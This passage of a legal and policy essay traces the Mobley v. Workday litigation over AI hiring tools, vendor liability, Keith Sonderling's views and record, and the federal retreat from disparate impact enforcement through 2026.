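Mobley sued Workday, but not the employers, in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency, a type of business that the discrimination statutes cover. She let him amend the complaint, and he added the theories that Workday was an indirect employer or the employers' agent.

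The EEOC supported all three theories in April 2024 without taking a position on whether Mobley's allegations were true. It argued that, if they were, Workday screened and referred applicants as employment agencies do, had significant control over access to jobs, and used hiring authority that employers had delegated to it.

On July 12, 2024, Judge Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed on the agent theory. She rejected the employment agency theory because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday finds candidates for employers, as employment agencies do, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

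Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the ADEA and ADA have similar provisions. Judge Lin reasoned that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting candidates. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) recounts her contrasting example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and filter out everyone over 40. The maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent in that case, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly took part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

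The theory is weakest on control. An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but an employer cannot inspect a vendor's secret scoring rules or direct how they operate. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it by turning off a feature, overriding a result or canceling the contract. Workday also relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), an appeals court decision against holding individual supervisors personally liable. Judge Lin considered that case different because the court had been worried about liability for employees with limited resources. Chang's argument is convincing for a product that customers can configure, but no appeals court has yet ruled on the theory in this case.

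### The rulings since 2025

In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. Workday had objected that the effects of its tools could vary by employer. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), she found that Mobley had adequately alleged a single policy: the use of Workday's AI recommendations to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants." The collective excludes people screened only on criteria that an employer chose. In July 2025, she extended the collective to cover AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before.

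About 1.1 billion applications went through Workday's software in the period at issue. Chang says they were processed, while Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, says they were rejected. The figure counts applications, not people, and one person may have submitted a hundred.

Workday then argued that the ADEA does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had reached that conclusion, but a California district court disagreed in 2017. Workday said the 2017 decision was no longer valid because in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Judge Lin ruled against Workday on March 6, 2026. HR Dive (2026) reports that she thought the 2017 decision had not depended on such deference and found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation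 persuasive anyway. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately because an appeal would not bring the case closer to an end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

This dispute shows a weakness in Sonderling's view that existing law is enough. The two appeals courts that disagree with Judge Lin cover states including Illinois and Florida. Older applicants there can challenge a biased hiring tool under the ADEA only if they prove intentional discrimination.

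On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday had allegedly directed its conduct from its headquarters in the state. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. The EEOC's 2022 guidance describes a chatbot that does much the same. In March she had dismissed an earlier version of the claim, brought by a cancer survivor with asthma, for lack of factual detail. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

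The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting evidence. In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Strydom explains that the data belong to the employers, and that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing the accounts that hold them. The court also let Workday withhold its bias tests of one tool, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. An employer that relies on its vendor's testing may therefore have no evidence to offer in its own defense.

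In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer turns on and configures the features. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective. The plaintiffs' statements describe the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

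If those numbers are right, the AI features cannot explain many of the rejections. But they do not show that the tools are fair, because statements from rejected applicants contain no pass rates. The plaintiffs' expert could not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

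### What vendor liability adds

Sonderling told Rocket-Hire that the EEOC's jurisdiction covers employers, unions and staffing agencies, but not hiring-technology vendors. He contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, which he said puts "more skin in the game for the vendors." Judge Lin's ruling and the EEOC's own brief both contradict his claim that vendors are not covered. The ruling allows applicants to sue a vendor under the same 1960s law he was describing.

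He did not mention *Mobley* in that interview, and the brief names the agency's lawyers, not its commissioners. His remarks suggest a narrower reading of the law than the EEOC's, but they are not a position on the case. He predicted that courts might set some of the "guardrails" for AI in hiring.

The case otherwise supports much of what Sonderling tells employers. Judge Lin saw no legal difference between delegating a hiring task to software and delegating it to a person, which is close to his own rule. Under her spreadsheet example, employers remain responsible for the filters they choose. Treating Workday as an agent adds a second defendant without releasing the employers that use its software. The fight over evidence also gives applicants a practical reason to sue employers, because employers own the data.

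Vendor liability matters most when many employers use the same model, as some of pymetrics' clients did. Without it, an applicant rejected by the shared model would have to sue each employer separately, even though the vendor is the one that can fix the model.

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* are suing the vendor under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so they would not have to prove bias or show that Eightfold was anyone's agent. They allege that Eightfold collected personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked candidates by "likelihood of success" without the candidates' knowledge or consent, according to HR Dive. A win could let applicants see and correct the information the vendor holds on them, but a score based on accurate information can still be discriminatory.

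## What he asked of government, and what government has done since 2025

Sonderling wanted the government to tell employers how the law applies to AI before anyone sued them. In 2021 he told Bloomberg Law that it would be unfair for employers to face lawsuits over hiring tools when "the federal agency responsible for administering the laws has said nothing." The EEOC issued guidance in 2022 and 2023, then withdrew it in January 2025. The Labor Department, where he has worked since early 2025, has revived several policy tools he favors, but it uses them mainly for wages, benefits and safety.

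### The tools he preferred to new rules

Guidance explains how an agency interprets a statute and adds no new duties. For race and sex discrimination, guidance is about the most the EEOC can offer, because Title VII does not let the agency write binding rules on what counts as discrimination. Sonderling said "all sides of the industry" had asked for guidance. Bradford Newman, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, told Bloomberg Law that he hoped for "common-sense regulations." Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who represents workers, wanted both regulations and guidelines, and said that most employers had no idea whether their tools promoted or undermined equality.

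An opinion letter gives more protection to the employer that requests it. The employer describes its situation, and the agency states in writing whether the practice is lawful. An employer that relies in good faith on a letter from the Wage and Hour Division has a complete defense to a claim for back pay. Title VII has a similar defense for employers that rely on a formal written opinion of the EEOC. The EEOC's two AI documents were too informal to qualify, so an employer could have followed them and still lost in court.

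Sonderling had used opinion letters himself. In April 2019, as acting head of the Wage and Hour Division, he signed one concluding that people who found work through an unnamed online marketplace were independent contractors, and so not covered by federal minimum wage and overtime law. The Biden administration withdrew the letter in February 2021, and the Labor Department reinstated it in May 2025. Opinion letters can give employers a quick answer, but the next administration may withdraw it.

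He also put some trust in companies' own rules. In *Filling the Void*, Sonderling and Kelley (2023) argued that the private sector should stay at the forefront of the national discussion on AI. They described companies that had published AI principles, checklists and templates, and universities and civil rights groups that had written ethical guidelines. They thought these efforts had brought large benefits and concluded that the organizers should work with the government.

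A checklist can help an employer that wants to comply and doesn't know how. But a company can abandon its own principles whenever they become inconvenient, and a rejected applicant generally can't enforce them. In New York City, few employers posted bias audits even under a law that required them for covered tools, so employers are unlikely to publish more when no law requires it.

In 2021 Sonderling was also interested in using commissioner charges to investigate hiring tools. These charges don't require a complaint from a worker, and any person or organization can request one by bringing information to an agency office. Of the methods he preferred, only this one could force an unwilling employer to hand over its data.

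### The wage program he wanted to copy

Sonderling's model for self-audits was the Payroll Audit Independent Determination program, or PAID, which the Wage and Hour Division started in 2018 while he was a senior official there. An employer that suspected it had underpaid workers checked its payroll, calculated what it owed and sent the figures to the division, which reviewed them and supervised the payments. Employers already under investigation or in litigation over the same pay practices could not take part.

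In return, the employer avoided civil penalties and the extra damages that can double an award of back pay. Workers could accept the money and give up the right to sue over the violations it covered, or refuse it and keep that right.

The program recovered over $7 million for nearly 11,000 workers, about $640 each, before the Biden administration ended it in January 2021. It was a small part of the division's work, since ordinary enforcement recovered more than $300 million in fiscal 2019 alone.

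Worker advocates and several Democratic state attorneys general said the program was too lenient with violators. An employer that had underpaid people for two years could settle by paying only the back wages, without interest or a penalty. Workers offered a check might also not know that they could get twice as much through a lawsuit.

Whether workers gained depends on what their employers would have done otherwise. The division can investigate only a small fraction of workplaces, so some of these workers would probably never have been paid. Others may have worked for companies that joined because they expected a lawsuit, and those workers may have lost money. The totals don't show how many workers were in each group.

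The model is also hard to transfer to hiring. A payroll audit is mostly arithmetic once the employer knows who was entitled to overtime, but an audit of a hiring tool requires a judgment about whether its scores relate to the job. It is also unclear whom to compensate. In the earlier résumé-screener example, 40 more women would have passed at the men's rate, but nobody could say which 40 or which of them would have been hired.

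PAID also gave employers a reason to come forward, because they received signed releases. The EEOC has no comparable program for hiring tools. If an employer audits its software and finds a disparity, applicants may try to obtain the audit as evidence, so lawyers often advise having counsel direct it to keep it confidential. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a law firm article in the National Law Review, gives that advice. Confidentiality protects the employer, but the public then learns nothing about the tool.

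### His record at the Labor Department

As deputy secretary, Sonderling oversaw the department's day-to-day operations, according to his official biography, the Department of Labor's *Keith Sonderling*. In June 2025 the department expanded its opinion letter program to five offices, covering wages, workplace safety, mine safety, benefit plans and veterans' employment. The next month it restarted its PAID self-audit program, extended it to cover some violations of family leave law, and promoted self-audits in other offices. When Trump chose Sonderling to lead the department, Tornone (2026), in *Trump taps acting Secretary Sonderling to lead DOL*, noted his support for such programs.

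Almost none of this concerns discrimination in hiring. The main exception is the veterans' office, which enforces a ban on discrimination against people who have served in the military. An employer unsure whether its résumé screener treats women fairly cannot get an answer from the Wage and Hour Division, because the EEOC enforces Title VII.

The department's AI policy has dealt mostly with training. In February 2026 it published an AI literacy framework, a voluntary guide for programs that teach people what AI can do, how to give it instructions and how to check its output. The framework may help workers who need to use AI on the job, but it does not help applicants whom AI has rejected.

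AI came up again at his confirmation hearing in July 2026. PLANADVISER reported that Republican senators asked him about retirement plan issues and AI in the workforce. Democrats pressed him on overtime pay, who counts as an independent contractor, and the department's treatment of its own staff. Senator Patty Murray said the department had fired the vast majority of employees in the office that protects federal contractors' workers from discrimination (Freking 2026, *Trump's Labor nominee touts experience and fraud prevention as he seeks confirmation*).

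### The contractor office

Murray meant the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the part of the Labor Department that had most to do with discriminatory hiring tools.

Its main authority came from Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965. The order banned discrimination by federal contractors and required them to collect and analyze workforce data and to look for and remove barriers to equal opportunity. It did not require quotas. Contractors under the office's jurisdiction employed more than 20% of the workforce, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families' *Legislative Recommendations for Anti-discrimination and Equal Employment Opportunity Requirements in Federal Contracting* (2026).

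OFCCP could choose a contractor for review without waiting for a complaint. From 2023 it asked the companies it reviewed for documents on their use of AI and algorithms in recruiting and hiring. These reviews partly solved the problem Sonderling had identified at the EEOC, where cases depend on complaints from applicants who do not know that software was used to assess them. In April 2024 OFCCP also told contractors that they could not pass their nondiscrimination duties on to a vendor. Sonderling holds the same view of employers generally.

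Trump revoked the 1965 order on January 21, 2025, almost two months before the Senate confirmed Sonderling as deputy secretary. OFCCP kept its authority over discrimination against disabled workers and veterans, which comes from statutes. The department finished dismantling the rest with final rules in August 2026, when Sonderling was acting secretary (Golden 2026, *Labor Department issues rules axing affirmative action requirements for contractors*). Another rule that month stopped contractors from collecting information on applicants' disabilities, according to Littler's *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability*. That makes it harder to check whether a contractor's software rejects disabled people more often than other applicants.

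Trump's January order also made contractors certify that they had no illegal diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. According to Parisi (2025), in *Trump's deputy labor secretary pick doesn't know what's considered DEI*, Sonderling did not know what counted as DEI under the new orders when senators questioned him that February. Contractors had to comply with the same orders without the advance guidance he had long said employers deserve.

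### The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC does not answer to the Labor Department, so its changes since Sonderling left are not his decisions.

The EEOC took down its AI guidance in late January 2025, days after Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The removal left employers without the explanation Sonderling had asked for in 2021, though it did not change the law.

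On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." The order told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025). The EEOC's enforcement plan still named hiring technology as a focus, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the order makes it difficult for the agency to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally.

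That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact by the end of the month. Jackson Lewis, another law firm, described the policy as a halt to such investigations. Workers whose charges the agency closed could still sue on their own. Under the same policy, the agency would presumably not pursue a commissioner charge against a tool that produced unequal results if there was no sign of intent to discriminate.

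The agency can still pursue employers that discriminate deliberately, such as by setting a filter to exclude older women, or that refuse a disabled applicant an accommodation. But it brings few lawsuits of any kind. Littler (2026) counted about 97 substantive suits in fiscal 2026, close to the previous year's number. The EEOC filed 143 in fiscal 2023.

Its next target is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule and explains how to prove that a test relates to the job. The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. By October it had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Although the policy is meant to help business, employers would lose a method of defending their tests that courts have long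 accepted, and applicants could still sue them.

The agency also plans to drop the guidelines' recordkeeping duties, including the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers break down their workforces by the same traits. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal defended such data as necessary for disparate impact work, according to Seyfarth Shaw. The selection records matter more for evaluating hiring tools, because the annual reports cover employees and not the applicants whom software rejected. Sonderling's method of judging a tool by its results requires knowing how many men and women passed, and an employer with no duty to keep those numbers may not have them.

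Sonderling does not appear to have said publicly, since returning to government, whether he supports the order against disparate impact. While he was acting secretary, the Labor Department carried out the president's policy by removing disparate impact liability from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programs receiving federal money, as Zhang (2026) reported. That does not show his own view of Title VII. In his February 2026 speech he still acknowledged that employers can be liable when hiring tools introduce bias, but he did not say whether he meant unintentional bias too.

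### The dispute over disparate impact and AI

The administration argues that an employer that can lose a lawsuit because of unequal results will watch the race of the people it hires and adjust its decisions to avoid trouble, and that those adjustments are themselves racial discrimination. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel adopted this reasoning in an opinion concluding that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* quotes the opinion's claim that such liability can "even coerce" employers into race-based decisions. Justice Antonin Scalia had already written in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that the Supreme Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with the Constitution's equal protection guarantee.

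The opinion would also make these cases much harder for applicants to win. According to the Justice Department, applicants would have to prove that a specific practice directly caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. The employer would only need to show that its practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Under the 1991 statute, applicants have to propose an alternative only if the employer first proves that its practice is job-related.

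The difference is especially large for AI. Suppose the women rejected by the résumé screener show that it passes women at a much lower rate than men, and the employer has no evidence that its scores predict job performance. The women win under the statute. Under the Justice Department's test, they would still have to describe a better version of a vendor's software that they have never seen.

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to January 2025, made the opposite case in September 2026. A tool built on data that does not properly represent all workers can unintentionally reject qualified people because of traits connected with race, sex or disability. A ban on intentional discrimination does little about such a tool. Disparate impact law requires the employer to show that the tool measures something the job requires, and Burrows thinks this gives employers and developers a reason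 to check that it works before they rely on it. She believes they need that reason because they are under commercial pressure to adopt AI quickly. In her view, employers would benefit too, since a tool that cannot predict performance also makes them miss out on good workers.

She replied to the Justice Department that the law protects every race and both sexes equally and forbids only unjustified disparities. She also rejected the administration's use of *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent Supreme Court decision on voting rights. In that case, a legislature deliberately used race to draw a district, whereas the employment provisions are race-neutral.

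The audits of language models support her point about equal protection. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favored Black names, presumably without being instructed to. A White applicant rejected by such a model might have trouble proving intent and would then need disparate impact law. The administration wants to protect White applicants from racial preferences, but it is giving up this way of doing so.

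Burrows's claim about incentives is plausible but harder to prove. Vendors such as pymetrics test their models for bias, and fear of liability is one likely reason, but employers also want tools that vendors can advertise as fair. She gave no example of a vendor fixing an AI tool because of disparate impact law.

The administration's objection is strongest when an employer uses race to change the result. If a vendor raised Black applicants' scores until the pass rates matched, it would be treating people differently by race, and the 1991 law already bans adjusting test scores by race. The objection is much weaker when the remedy is to drop an irrelevant criterion. A screener that stops penalizing career breaks helps women who raised children, but it applies the same rule to a man who cared for a parent. The question is harder when a vendor trains several models, compares their pass rates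 by race and sells the one with the smallest gap. The vendor considered race when choosing the model, but the model treats every applicant alike. *Ricci* does not seem to forbid this if it happens before anyone applies, though the Supreme Court has not decided such a case.

Both sides say they want employers to hire on merit, but they disagree about who should have to prove that a test measures it. Burrows has the better argument for AI hiring tools, because the employer and vendor have the data and software, and the applicant usually has neither.

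### What private suits can still do

The Justice Department's opinion does not change Title VII. It binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and judges need not follow it. The EEOC still treats the 1991 provisions as law. It justified withdrawing its old guidelines on English-only workplace rules by saying they conflicted with the burden of proof Congress set that year.

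Applicants can therefore still bring disparate impact cases, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* are doing. They must first file a charge with the EEOC. After the agency closes the charge and sends a right-to-sue notice, they have 90 days to file a Title VII lawsuit. States can also enforce their own laws. Experts interviewed by Law360 in May 2025 expected states and private plaintiffs to take the lead on AI bias as the EEOC withdrew.

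Private plaintiffs can't fully replace the EEOC, which can demand records during an investigation, before anyone files a lawsuit. Applicants usually have to describe a plausible case of discrimination before a court will order the employer to hand over anything, and Mobley's first complaint failed because it didn't include enough facts. Applicants also have to find lawyers willing to pay for statistical experts in cases that mostly yield back pay, although an employer that loses may have to pay the lawyers' fees. Lawyers may take a nationwide case with thousands of applicants, but they probably won't take the case of one person rejected by a small company's software.

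These suits also depend on the courts continuing to accept disparate impact law. Employers and vendors can now use the Justice Department's constitutional arguments in their own defense. If the Supreme Court accepted those arguments, applicants would lose the federal claim as well.
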